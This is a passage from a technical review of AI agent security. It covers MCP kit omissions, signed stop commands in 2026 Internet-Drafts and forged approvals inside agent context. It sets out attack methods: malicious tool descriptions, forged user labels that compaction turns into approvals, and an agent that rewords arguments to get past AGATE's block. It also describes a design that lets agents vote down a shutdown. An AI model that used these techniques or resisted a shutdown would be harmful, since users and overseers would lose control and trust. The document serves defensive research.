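The evidence on this question is better for MCP. Most developers build clients and servers with one of MCP's official software kits, so a rule missing from a kit will often be missing from their programs too. In March 2026, Yang, Bai and Lu checked the ten kits that then existed against the June 2025 revision of MCP (*Compatibility at a Cost*, 2026).

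They counted 275 clauses in that revision. Of these, 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements, which the specification marks with the word MUST. Another 78 are requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as when a server uses HTTP. The other 138 are recommendations or options, marked with words such as SHOULD and MAY.

A program extracted the functions in each kit and the conditions under which the code calls them. A language model then searched this list for the code relevant to a clause, read that code and judged whether it implemented the clause. The tool reported omissions in 1,270 (46%) of the 2,750 combinations of clause and kit. The Go kit had the fewest, with 80, and the PHP kit had the most. The paper gives two figures for PHP, 211 and 202. Only 202 is consistent with the 73 clauses the paper lists as implemented in PHP, and using that figure would lower the total to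 1,261.

To measure the tool's accuracy, reviewers examined 20 reported omissions and 20 clauses reported as implemented in each kit. On average, 86% of the reported omissions in the sample were real (precision), and the tool found 87% of the real omissions in the sample (recall). These results suggest that, across all ten kits, about 1,100 of the reported omissions are real and the tool missed nearly 200 others. The overall rate is therefore probably about right, but individual findings need checking, since 7 of the 20 omissions sampled for the Python kit were false alarms.

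### Tool changes without notice

In the audit's main example, the harm comes from a missing signal. An MCP server gives the client a list of its tools, each with a description that the language model reads. When the list changes, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one. Yang and colleagues describe what can happen if it doesn't:

1. The user connects to a server whose tools look harmless.
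2. The server's operator adds malicious instructions to a tool's description.
3. The server sends no notice, so neither the user nor the client learns of the change.
4. The client later receives the new description and passes it to the model, which may follow the instructions.

For example, the wholesaler's order tool might gain an instruction for the model to include the restaurant's contracts with other suppliers in every order. The TypeScript kit automatically sends a notice when a tool changes. The Python kit has a function to send one, but the function that adds tools never calls it.

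Fixing the Python kit would help users of honest servers, and it would also help if an attacker could alter a tool's description but not the rest of the server's code. It wouldn't stop the attacker in the example, who runs the server and can remove the notice from any kit. MCP's security team replied that servers should do this "as a best practice", but a dishonest server will not follow that advice.

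A client shouldn't depend on a notice from the party that benefits from withholding it. It can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description the user has approved, and compare it with a hash of the current description before the model sees that description. If the hashes differ, the client asks the user again. The July 2026 revision makes this a little easier by recommending that servers list their tools in a consistent order, so clients can compare whole lists.

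Developers often reword tool descriptions for harmless reasons, so comparing descriptions can produce many warnings, which users may approve without reading. Comparing text also can't detect when a dishonest server changes what a tool does but leaves its description alone.

### Are the omissions dangerous?

A language model then judged whether an attacker could exploit each omission, and it rated 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable. This is hard to believe because, by the tool's estimated error rate, the kit does implement the rule in roughly 160 of those 1,265 cases, so there is no omission to exploit.

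The test is too easy to pass. It counts an omission as exploitable if the attacker gains control over a message's content or timing, and almost every clause in a communication protocol concerns one or the other. Yang and colleagues had reviewers measure the accuracy of the first step, but they didn't measure this step in the same way.

One recommendation, for example, is that users should be able to configure how often their software sends pings (short messages that test a connection). The Python kit had no such setting, and the paper treats this as a way to overload the other side. But an attacker can write software that sends too many pings, whatever the official kit offers. The maintainers gave the report a low priority, and the July 2026 revision removed pings.

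The Python client checked that it had an unexpired access token but not which authorisation server had issued it, so it could send one server's token to another. A dishonest server that received the token might be able to act as the user, and could pass even a correct ownership check. The maintainers gave this report their highest priority. The July revision also explicitly forbids clients from reusing credentials with a different authorisation server.

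The team submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20 of them:

| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python kit | 20 | 15 |
| Go kit | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript kit | 1 | 1 |

The Python maintainers gave five reports high priority and marked the five they didn't acknowledge as duplicates of a proposal for conformance tests. This is a good response, but it mainly confirms that features were missing. For safety, the public reports described each problem as a missing feature and left out how to exploit it, so maintainers who labelled a report "ready for work" were not confirming an attack.

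The paper attributes the omissions to MCP's many optional clauses and recommends making the most important ones mandatory. Its own data offer little support for this, because the ten kits omitted mandatory rules about as often as the others. Across all ten, optional or conditional clauses were omitted in 995 of 2,160 possible cases (46%), and unconditional requirements in 275 of 590 (47%). Some of those requirements may apply to the finished application and not the kit, which would excuse the omission. Even so, changing SHOULD to MUST probably won't achieve much unless somebody tests for compliance.

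The maintainers invited the team to contribute to their conformance tests, which check kits automatically. Kits have since improved, at least by that measure. The Ruby kit had 167 omissions in the audit, and the Model Context Protocol project reports that version 1.0 of the kit passes all the conformance tests. But a kit can pass every test without checking who owns a task, because the tests exclude that rule. To see whether a kit checks ownership, a developer can create a task with one account, try to cancel it with another, and confirm that the task keeps running.

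## Signed stop commands and receipts in Internet-Drafts of 2026

The cancel messages in MCP and A2A carry no signature of their own and stop one piece of work at a time. Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 deal with orders that can halt an agent or a company's whole fleet of agents, and with proof that such an order took effect. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. Each of these three is one person's work, and the IETF has endorsed none of them.

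*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), also called AIGCSEP, describes a protocol for commerce between agents that includes an emergency stop. The draft dates from 8 June and is still in its first version. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes regional authorities that license agents and can shut them down. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months, and this one expired on 30 July 2026. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) covers the evidence that a stop command arrived and worked. Its first version is dated 30 August, and Abak replaced it with a longer one on 4 September.

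### A stop command, field by field

Howlett's sample command stops one agent at an invented company. With the restaurant's details filled in, it looks like this:

```
{
  "stop_command": {
    "level":     1,
    "scope":     "/org/restaurant/instance/buying-agent-01",
    "reason":    "duplicate orders",
    "issued_by": "/org/restaurant",
    "timestamp": "2026-10-07T14:00Z",
    "expires":   null,
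    "signature": "..."
  }
}
```

The level sets how severe the stop is. Level 0 suspends the agent, which keeps its state and queues incoming requests until the same or a higher authority resumes it. Level 1 ends the session and voids any payment that has not settled, but the operator may restart the agent. Level 2 stops everything at once, and no new agent may start within the scope until the same or a higher authority signs a resume order.

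The scope is a place in a hierarchy, and the stop covers everything beneath it. The issuer field gives the sender's place in the same hierarchy. A company signs its stops with a key that the holder of the hierarchy's root key has certified. Howlett doesn't specify which fields the signature covers or how to put them into one canonical form.

More seriously, another sample shows a user called Smith suspending an agent with a command signed by the session key, the only key the agent itself holds. Elsewhere the draft bars agents from the governance system and gives people separate credentials, so the sample is probably a mistake. A developer who copied it would let an agent sign stops in its owner's name, including stops for the owner's other agents.

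The meaning of "expires" is also unclear. Smith's command has a timestamp of 20:15 and an expiry of 22:00, which could mean either that the suspension ends at 22:00 or that receivers must not accept the command after that time. A null expiry is sensible under the first reading, for a stop that should last until someone lifts it, but under the second it makes the command valid forever.

### Who may stop whom

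An issuer may stop only what is at or below its own level in the hierarchy. In Howlett's example, the levels run from the federal government through a state, a company and a user to a single agent. The restaurant could stop its buying agent or all its agents, and the state could stop the agents of both businesses. The wholesaler could not stop the restaurant's agents, because its valid key proves only its identity, not its authority over them. The rule also limits what a thief could do with the restaurant's key, which could not stop the wholesaler's agents.

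Signing a stop command helps only if the receiver checks the signature, scope and time. Howlett forbids issuers to send a stop beyond their scope, but someone who steals an issuer's key will ignore that. The draft's procedure goes straight from the signed command to its enforcement and includes none of these checks. Howlett presumably expects them, since the signature is useless without them, but a developer who follows the procedure literally won't add them.

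A receiver that applied the rule would have to reject the order in one of the draft's own samples, in which the US Federal Trade Commission halts a whole company. The draft's hierarchy places the company beneath the federal government and New Jersey, with the commission on a different branch. The company's sample rules also list who may stop it, and the commission isn't on the list. Howlett allows several hierarchies to coexist, so the commission might have authority in another one, but the sample doesn't mention any.

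The receiver needs a trustworthy record of which organisation is beneath which. It also cannot rely on comparing the beginnings of the two paths. The company's path starts with "/org" and the government's with "/gov", so that test would reject even a stop from the federal government.

### Can an old stop work twice?

Suppose the restaurant stops buying-agent-01 at 14:00, fixes the fault and restarts the agent under the same name at 15:00. At 15:05 an attacker resends the recorded command. The signature is valid, the scope matches and the command has no expiry time.

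The draft doesn't require the receiver to reject a recorded stop command that is sent again. The command has no unique number and doesn't identify the session it was meant for, and the draft doesn't limit how old a command may be. The company's signing key lasts one to three years, so a recorded command could remain usable for that long.

The attacker still needs a copy of the command and a way to deliver it. Control messages travel over connections on which both sides prove their identity, which keeps most outsiders from getting either. A dishonest employee or a compromised component inside the control system could get both. Howlett also requires a ledger entry for every stop. If the entry includes the signed command, anyone who can read the ledger can copy it.

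An operator could prevent the attack on a single agent by giving every session a new name. The sample name "agent-session-01" suggests this practice, but the draft doesn't require it. New names also wouldn't help against a recorded stop command for the whole company.

The draft contains the data for a partial fix, because every agent carries a signed badge that shows when its validity began. A receiver could reject any Level 1 stop older than the agent's current badge, so it would reject the 14:00 command if the badge was issued at 15:00. Level 2 needs a different fix, because a halt must also apply to agents that try to start later. If a regulator halts the restaurant's agents in May and lifts the halt in June, a copy of the May order that arrives in July may look like a halt that is still in force.

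A unique number on each halt, repeated in the resume order that lifts it, would solve this. It would also prevent someone from replaying June's resume order to release agents from a later halt. Howlett gives no format for resume orders.

### Stolen keys and dishonest authorities

In Aylward's design, a kernel carries out the shutdown. The kernel is trusted software that the agent can't modify. The regional Authority can trigger a shutdown with a signed order, and the operator can trigger one with an authenticated emergency stop. The kernel can also start one itself if it detects tampering or can't reach the Authority.

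An Authority needs signatures from several regions to shut down a whole fleet. A thief with one region's key can't stop the fleet with a single order, but could probably send a separate order to each agent, because only the fleet-wide command needs the extra signatures. A cap on how many agents one key can stop in an hour would make that attack much slower.

A dishonest Authority can also keep an agent stopped by withholding the token that any agent needs to restart. Aylward lets operators appeal to an independent board against a quarantine, which cuts an agent off from networks and cloud services, but mentions no appeal against a shutdown. In Howlett's hierarchy, a higher authority can lift a suspension or a halt imposed by a lower one.

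High-risk agents must enter "restricted mode" after five minutes offline, so an intermediary without a key can take them out of normal service by blocking their connection for longer than that.

For its two highest risk tiers, the AIGA draft adds a defence against a compromised Authority. If a fleet receives a validly signed order that looks abnormal, such as one to shut down a hospital, its agents vote on it. If more than 75% vote to reject the order, the fleet ignores it, enters restricted mode and alerts a board of human reviewers.

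The vote may not keep the hospital's agents working, because Aylward defines restricted mode in two ways. Under one definition, agents may still carry out safe operations approved in advance. Under the other, they may only communicate with the Authority and wait for instructions, so the hospital's agents would stop working even if the attacker lost the vote.

An attacker can also try to win the vote by keeping agents from voting. If the threshold applies to the whole fleet, rejecting a shutdown in a fleet of 100 takes 76 votes, so cutting off 25 agents is enough to let a forged shutdown through.

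The vote also gives agents a way to reject a genuine shutdown. To counter collusion, Aylward has each agent sign its vote with a key in protected hardware, which prevents one agent from voting many times. But a signature doesn't show that the agent judged the order honestly. Agents that run the same model may share the fault that made the shutdown necessary, and could all vote the same way. Restricted mode is a useful safeguard if the kernel enforces it and the agents can't vote to end it.

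### False reports that an agent has stopped

Someone who wants an agent to keep working can forge a report that it has stopped. The operator then believes the problem is over and stops looking.

Howlett's procedure offers little protection against this. The issuer's side records the stop in the ledger under its own signature and the agent's owner gets a notification, but nobody asks the agent or its handler for a receipt. An auditor who verifies the entry can confirm that the restaurant ordered a stop, but not that the agent obeyed. Elsewhere the draft requires the handler's signature on every ledger entry, which might show that the handler knew of the order, but not that the agent stopped.

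Abak separates four kinds of evidence. The enforcement point is the component that can stop the agent, such as the program that runs its tool calls.

| Record | Who makes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The issuer's side | The stop left the issuer's system |
| Receipt | The enforcement point | It read this stop and matched it to the expected one |
| Enforcement | The enforcement point | It reports that it applied the stop, refused it, changed nothing or doesn't know |
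| Effect | An observer | For example, the agent placed no orders between 14:01 and 14:10 |

No record can substitute for a later one. Each must include the stop's unique ID and a digest, a hash of the exact instruction or of an agreed part of it. If a gateway changes a stop's scope from "entire-order" to "unpaid-items", the digest in the agent's receipt won't match the sender's, and the sender learns that the agent received a different instruction. The ID prevents an attacker from presenting an old receipt as proof of a new stop.

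Howlett's command has no unique ID, so it doesn't meet Abak's first requirement. Adding one would help against both replayed stops and false receipts.

Abak also forbids treating a missing acknowledgement as success. That doesn't mean the stop failed, because the agent may have stopped but its receipt may be late or lost. The correct status is "unconfirmed", and the operator has to decide what to do.

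### A stop that never reaches the agent

Suppose the restaurant's control program sends its stops through a gateway:

1. At 14:00:00 the program sends stop 31 for the buying agent and records its ID and digest.
2. At 14:00:01 the gateway replies "accepted".
3. The gateway crashes and loses the stop before passing it on.
4. At 14:03 the buying agent orders 40 kilograms of sea bass.
5. At 14:05 the deadline for a receipt passes.

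A program that takes "accepted" to mean "stopped" would tell the manager at 14:00:01 that the agent had stopped, about three minutes before the fish order. Under Abak's rules, the reply shows only that the gateway accepted the message. A program that follows these rules reports at 14:05 that delivery is unconfirmed and enforcement is unknown. If it also checks recent activity with the restaurant's payment provider, it finds the 14:03 order and can tell the manager that the agent is still buying. The manager can then have the provider block the agent's payments.

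Besides dropping the message, a dishonest gateway could forge a receipt from the agent, unless the agent signs its receipts with a key the gateway doesn't hold. The agent, or whoever controls it, could also falsely sign "applied" and keep placing orders.

Only an outside observer can expose that second lie. Under Abak, an observer counts as independent only if it is independent of both the issuer and the enforcement point, and a different program name or signing key doesn't prove this. The payment provider is a better observer than the wholesaler because the wholesaler profits from every order.

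An accurate "applied" status can still mislead the manager about earlier orders. If an order reached the wholesaler at 13:59 and the agent applied the stop at 14:00, the fish may arrive anyway. Abak's September version forbids relabelling the earlier order as blocked, so the restaurant has to cancel it separately.

That version also covers agents that can act by more than one route. Suppose the restaurant stops ten agents, each of which can order through the wholesaler's server or by email, with a separate enforcement point for each route. The report must then account for 20 results. If 17 are confirmed and three are unconfirmed, the restaurant can't claim that all its agents have received the stop. The operator must fix the list of 20 before looking at the receipts, because otherwise it could leave out the three unconfirmed results.

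The list may be incomplete. If it omits the agents' ability to order by telephone, for example, all 20 results can be confirmed while that route stays open. Abak requires the report to state whether someone has verified that the list is complete or the operator has only declared it complete. Readers then know that a route may be missing, though not which one.

There is little evidence yet on how well these rules work in practice. Abak reported in August that a reference program produced the expected results in all 12 test cases, but both the program and the cases came from Abak's own project. In the September version, Abak reports no independent implementations and asks for some. Neither Howlett nor Aylward reports any tests of a stop.

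### What signed stops cost

Storing a signing key more safely often makes it slower to use. Howlett requires the holder of a hierarchy's root key to keep it offline and to get several people's approval for every use. This makes the key hard to steal, but a top-level stop signed with it must wait until those people approve and someone fetches the key. The holder could delegate these stops to a lower key that is always online, which would be faster in an emergency but easier for an intruder to misuse.

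Delivering a shutdown order can add to the delay. Aylward lists the messages between agents and the Authority but gives no format for the order. If the Authority sends it in its reply to an agent's regular check-in, a low-risk agent that checks in hourly could keep working for up to an hour.

Requiring several signatures protects against key theft but makes a genuine stop more likely to fail. Suppose each of three regions has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a 5% chance of being unavailable when someone needs a stop, and that these events are independent.

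| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can stop the fleet | Chance that a genuine stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% a year | 0.01% per stop |
| Any two of three | 0.03% a year | 0.73% per stop |

The second signature cuts the thief's chance of forging a stop by about 2.9 percentage points and raises the chance that a genuine stop fails by about 0.7 points. If operators need one genuine fleet-wide stop a year, the second signature is worthwhile only if a missed stop does less than about four times as much harm as a forged one. If they need one every 25 years, the limit rises to about 100 times. Multiple signatures therefore suit stops that operators will almost never need and that would do great damage if forged, such as one for every hospital agent in a region. They are much less suitable for a stop that covers a single buying agent.

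Revoking a stolen key can also do damage. In Howlett's design, a company uses the same key to sign stop commands and its agents' badges, and service providers must refuse any agent whose badge is no longer valid. If the restaurant revokes a stolen key, all the badges signed with it fail too, and none of the restaurant's agents can buy anything until they have new ones. Revoking the key therefore has the same effect as the forged stop it was meant to prevent. A separate key that can only sign stops would avoid this.

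Revoking one agent's badge is nevertheless a strong way to stop it, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the sea bass example, the manager could have the buying agent's badge revoked. Service providers would then refuse the agent and its spending would freeze, even if the gateway had lost the stop command or the agent had ignored it. The agent could still act on computers it already controlled.

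Abak warns that an attacker can also force a shutdown by withholding receipts. Suppose the restaurant stops one order, and its control program suspends the whole agent if no receipt arrives within a minute. An intermediary could get the agent suspended without forging anything, by letting the stop through but dropping the receipt. The program could limit the damage by asking the wholesaler to hold that one order while a person investigates.

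Any central authority that can stop many agents is an attractive target. Howlett writes that the protocol has no global kill switch, but whoever controls the root key of a national hierarchy can halt every agent in it and prevent new ones from starting.

An attacker might not need that key. Before accepting any connection, service providers must check the agent's badge against a public registry. They may store the result for a limited time, but the draft doesn't say what to do if the registry is unreachable when that time runs out. A provider that follows the requirement strictly would then have to refuse every agent. Anyone who could flood the registry with traffic for long enough could therefore stop the restaurant, and every other business that uses the system, from buying anything through its agent.

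## Forged approvals and lost origins inside an agent's context

The stop commands in the 2026 drafts are separate messages, so a program can check each signature before acting. But an approval often reaches an agent as a sentence in the text its language model reads. Anyone who can add to that text can forge an approval, and the agent may later delete the evidence of who wrote it.

### One sequence, several authors

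An agent's harness, the program that runs its loop, sends the model the user's instructions, tool results and any fetched web pages as one sequence of tokens. The harness usually marks each message with a role, such as user or tool, and developers train models to give the user's messages more weight. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the model has no separate channel that only the user can write to.

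A restaurant's buying agent may open a fish supplier's page containing a claim that the restaurant has approved all of this month's payments. The agent's model then receives that claim in the same context as the chef's real orders. It can still tell that the claim came from a web page because the harness placed it inside a tool result. If that marker is lost, or an attacker forges a different one, the model can mistake the supplier's claim for the restaurant's approval. This is provenance laundering, which makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source.

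### How a summary loses the speaker

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness compacts it by having a model write a summary and then discarding the original messages. The agent continues from the summary.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested this step in nine open-source coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) convert the conversation into one string for the summariser, with a text label before each message to show who wrote it. They don't check whether a message itself contains such a label, so a web page can include a line that starts with the user's label. Nothing in the string distinguishes that line from one the user typed. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) send the summariser a structured list,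 with each message's role in a separate field that the text of a web page can't change.

The attack can succeed even when the summariser works as intended. The summariser is meant to preserve the user's decisions, so it copies the forged line into the part of the summary that records them. The harness then discards the tool result that showed where the line came from.

In the main test, a tool result contained a forged approval to run a setup script. Three models each wrote five summaries per harness, using that harness's own summarising prompt and message format. The summaries credited the approval to the user in 72 of 75 runs for the five harnesses with text labels, and in none of 60 for the four with separate role fields. A language model judged the summaries, and a second model from another company agreed on all 18 it checked.

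Whether the summary credits the user with the approval depends mostly on the forged label. In a separate test of pi, it did so in 87% of runs when the planted text had a forged label and in 6% when the same words had none. In the harnesses with separate role fields, the summary often kept the approval too, but attributed it to a document.

In every run, pi's summary attributed the forged approval to the user, at conversation lengths from about 2,800 tokens to about 908,000, close to the model's limit. Summarising again didn't correct the error. Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 conversations five times in a row with pi's prompt, and the fifth summary still attributed to the user everything that the first one had.

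### From a false approval to an action

A false approval in the summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple agent that could run commands and counted how often it ran the attacker's script, which was harmless:

| Length of conversation | Forged approval | Real approval | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
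| About 263,000 tokens | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In a long conversation, the approval becomes one line in a detailed summary, and the agent is more likely to investigate before it runs anything. The agent ran the script without investigating less often for both real and forged approvals, and the drop was equally large, so it was being cautious about the script rather than detecting the forgery.

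A forged line can also work as a stop signal. When the summary contained a laundered instruction to leave a directory alone, agents avoided the directory in 92% of their plans, compared with 98% when the instruction was real and 6% when there was none. The result covers plans, not completed edits, but an attacker could use the same method to keep a reviewing agent away from a file with a backdoor.

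For a more realistic test, Dabirsiaghi ran the actual pi program with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. A scripted user asked for help with a failing test, and the project's instructions linked to a setup guide on the attacker's server. The guide included one forged line stating that the user had already approved its setup script. The agent read the guide, inspected the script and declined to run it. The user then compacted the conversation and asked what came next. In three of six runs, the agent then ran the script.

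Six comparison runs used the same guide without the forged line. The agent ran the script in one of them, at the very start before any compaction, and never ran it in the other five. With so few runs, all three later executions would fall in the runs with the forged line by chance about 12% of the time, so this result is weak by itself. The controlled test in the table supports it, because five out of five against none is much harder to explain by chance.

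The user's last message also affected whether the agent ran the script. In three runs where the message was only "ok", the agent never ran it. When the user said they wanted the tests to pass that night, the agent sometimes ran it even without the forged line, perhaps because it treated the urgency as permission.

### When the agent's own refusal survives

Dabirsiaghi found that the results of the live runs depended largely on what happened to the agent's earlier audit (its inspection of the script and its reasons for refusing). The summary kept the refusal as a constraint in about half the runs and dropped or weakened it in the rest. One summary kept the agent's concerns, such as the script coming over an unencrypted connection, but added that the user had now approved running it.

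A follow-up used prepared conversations of about 112,000 tokens, each containing a thorough audit that ended in a refusal. Across five versions and two models, the agent executed the script in 1 of 50 runs. Only 30 of those runs included a forged user approval, so 1 in 30 is the fairer comparison with the 3 in 6.

The contrast suggests that a surviving audit protects the agent, but the audit wasn't the only difference. The live conversation recorded in most detail had only about 16,000 tokens, and agents act on approvals less often in long conversations. By the study's count, the audit was also missing from 6 of the 30 summaries with a forged approval, and the agent ran the script in at most one of those six cases.

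Better evidence comes from one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Terra, in two long conversations that each had a forged approval near the end. The agent ran the script in 4 of 5 runs when the conversation contained no audit, and in none of 5 when it contained one. The conversations also differed in other ways.

In some versions of the attack, the planted text also falsely claimed that the agent had checked the script and found it safe. This mostly failed, because a summariser can compare such a claim with the tool results in the conversation. Several summaries described the claimed checks as unsupported. A summariser can't check a user's approval this way, because a person can approve something without leaving any other trace. But if the agent has written down its reasons for refusing, the summariser can compare a forged approval with those reasons.

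The results are probably too pessimistic for more obviously dangerous commands. In live tests the agent never ran a script that would steal credentials, even when its summary listed the script as approved by the user. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, so every recorded execution used an OpenAI model. The attack texts were generic, though, and one that named the victim's project might work better. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security vendor, but has published the code and data, so others can repeat the tests.

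### Repairing the summary

The simplest fix is to escape the labels by altering any that appear inside a message so they no longer look real. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce the attack's success rate to that of unlabelled text, about 6% for pi. That estimate is based on text that never had a label, not on a test of escaped labels. Sending the roles in a separate field, as four of the harnesses already do, is a larger change but removes the vulnerability completely.

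Telling the summariser to ignore planted instructions works less well. Gemini CLI's prompt includes such a rule, and Dabirsiaghi applied it to conversations with text labels. The share of forged lines credited to the user fell from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model, from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% with a Zhipu model. A summariser can follow the rule and still record a forged line as the user's decision, because nothing indicates that anybody else wrote it.

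The harness can also check the finished summary against the user's actual messages, which it still holds. Requiring an exact match rejected between 72% and 100% of legitimate claims, because a good summary rewords things. A better check marks a claim as having no known author if it resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the laundered approvals and wrongly marked 2% of 324 legitimate claims. But the legitimate claims came from only four conversations, and none of the attacks tried to evade the check. An attacker could probably evade it by copying the user's way of writing.

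### Tracing each argument to its source

Checking the summary protects only what it says about the user. Another approach checks the action itself by recording where each value in a tool call came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) does this with a graph that links the user's request and every tool call to the later calls that use data from them. It divides the tools that fetch information into trusted ones, such as the agent's own contact list, and untrusted ones, such as incoming email, whose content outsiders can write.

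For example, the chef asks the buying agent to pay this week's invoice from Harbour Fish. The agent searches the inbox, follows a link in an email to the invoice, and prepares a payment:

```
chef's request  -- sender -------------> read_email
read_email      -- web address --------> fetch_page
fetch_page      -- account, amount ----> pay
chef's request  -- payee --------------> pay
```

To count the untrusted steps behind a value, Agent-Sentry works backwards through the graph. The chef's request counts as 0. Any value from an untrusted tool counts as 1 plus the highest count among that tool's own inputs:

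- An output of `read_email` has a count of 1 + 0 = 1.
- An output of `fetch_page` has a count of 1 + 1 = 2.
- The account and the amount therefore have a count of 2, and the payee has a count of 0.

Sequeira and Iqbal treat a count of two or more as a sign of a laundered injection, in which an attacker's text passes through several untrusted sources before reaching the action. But an honest supplier who emails a link to a real invoice produces the same graph, so the count is only one of 17 measurements the system uses. Another is the share of arguments that come from untrusted tools, here two out of three.

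A classifier trained on past runs turns the measurements into a probability that the call is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. Between those thresholds, it checks whether the call's values appear in a list from earlier legitimate runs. If a value is new or comes from an untrusted source, Agent-Sentry uses a separate language model to allow or block the call based on the user's request and a short excerpt of the source.

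Checking both a value's origin and the user's request can settle cases that a plain list of approved values can't. In the tests, one email address belonged to someone the user wanted to email in some tasks, but was the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list must either include or exclude that address. Agent-Sentry detected that the address had come from an untrusted source, and its language model then determined that the user had not asked to email anyone.

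To test the system, Sequeira and Iqbal generated 5,380 recorded runs by seven agents, of which 3,299 were legitimate and 2,081 were successful attacks. They also used 126 legitimate runs and 544 attacks recorded from tasks in two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. One version of the system uses the trained classifier, and the other uses rules that a program selects from past runs.

| Version | Fitted on | Tested on | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
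|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Generated runs | Other generated runs | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Classifier | Generated runs | Public tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Rules | Generated runs | Public tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Rules | Part of the public tasks | The rest | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Rules | All the public tasks | The same tasks | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row, which overstate the system's performance because it had already seen every run in the test. On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier interrupted more than a third of legitimate runs. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute this partly to the public tasks, in which users typically tell the agent to take every detail from a file. That is a fair point about the benchmark, but restaurants pay invoices in much the same way.

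Even the best result would produce many false alarms where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a system that blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs would stop about 37 of them for every attack it caught.

The language model that makes the final decision was about as accurate by itself as the whole system on the generated runs, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. But it took 2.4 seconds per run, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the whole system, which consults it for only 3.1% of actions. With a less carefully written prompt, the model allowed only 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks.

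A more basic weakness is that the harness relies on the agent's own model to identify where each value came from. If a summary has credited a supplier's account number to the chef, the model may mistakenly identify the chef as the source. The harness cross-checks the model's answers, for example by searching earlier untrusted results for the same value. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this reduces but does not remove the reliance on the model.

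### Approvals that text cannot create

A tool call's arguments don't usually include the user's permission, so tracing them doesn't show whether the user gave it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking program of the same name that sits between a harness and its tools. The program checks who authorised an action and, independently, where the action's data came from, and it keeps a separate record of each.

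Permission can come from rules that the operator wrote in advance or from an approval event in the harness, such as a click in its confirmation window. AGATE stores the approval outside the conversation, together with a hash of the tool's name and the exact arguments. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes, covers one session and allows three uses. AGATE also requires a new approval if a request crosses a protected boundary and repeats an earlier effect, so a single approval shouldn't let an agent pay the same invoice three times.

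If the chef approves a payment of €480 to one account and the agent then tries to pay a different account, the hash no longer matches and AGATE prompts the chef for approval again. Neither a sentence in a web page nor a faulty summary can add an approval to this record. The approval therefore has the authority, binding and freshness that a sentence in the context lacks.

To trace data to its source, AGATE stores hashes of overlapping 12-character pieces of the files and web pages that the agent reads. Before the agent sends anything across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for the same pieces in the outgoing fields and applies the operator's rules about where data from each source may go.

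The two checks catch different problems. In one scenario, without AGATE, agents on both platforms tested merged records from an outside file, including a forged user approval, into their session history. The operator might reasonably have allowed the agent to add to its history, but that permission does not establish that the added records are true. Based on their analysis of the design, Zhang and colleagues say the data check could have blocked the copying if the operator had declared the history a protected destination, but they did not test this.

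In a refund task used to test AGATE, an attacker-controlled file contained a forged statement that the user had given standing permission for two refunds. When the operator had allowed no tools in advance, AGATE denied the refund because nobody had approved it. But if the operator has already allowed the refund tool broadly, the request passes the permission check without any approval, and only the data check remains. Protection against forged approvals therefore depends on operators not broadly allowing sensitive tools for convenience.

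The wider test covered 63 scenarios with synthetic data, run twice on each of two platforms, for a total of 252 runs. Twelve scenarios involved business tools such as refunds and email. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record its findings, the agent made the targeted tool call at least once in all 12. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent did so in two. In one of those two, the message went to its proper recipient, so the call was probably legitimate. The study doesn't give a reliable rate of prevented attacks, because the platforms differed in more than whether AGATE could block calls, and making the call doesn't always mean that the attack succeeded.

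The other call was a real failure. An agent had found a forged approval to delete email permanently, and AGATE blocked its first attempt because the arguments contained text from an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the arguments so that they no longer matched that text, and the deletion request went through to a simulated mailbox. Agents often reword a call after an error, so the agent could get past the check without knowing how AGATE worked.

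AGATE also interfered with ordinary work. It denied at least one action in 6 of 11 legitimate file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials in total, five blocked ordinary reuse of a file's content, two occurred because different files had the same name, and one correctly enforced the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these tasks the agents completed anyway, so 6 of 11 isn't a task failure rate. But copying text between documents is much of what office agents do, and AGATE often can't distinguish it from theft without a more detailed policy.

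### Labelling hidden text at the moment of decoding

An attacker can try to get text into an agent before any record of the text's origin begins. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, consider an instruction hidden in the logo of an email signature. The sender slightly alters the image's pixels or metadata, so a person sees an ordinary logo and a text filter has no text to inspect. The instruction becomes readable only when one of the recipient's tools extracts hidden text from the image. One agent then passes that text to others as an ordinary result.

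Their defence starts the record at the extraction. All tool calls pass through a trusted layer in the MCP system, which works in four steps:

1. When a tool on its list of decoders returns text, the layer labels the text "untrusted" and signs the label with an HMAC.
2. It records that untrusted text has entered this agent's context.
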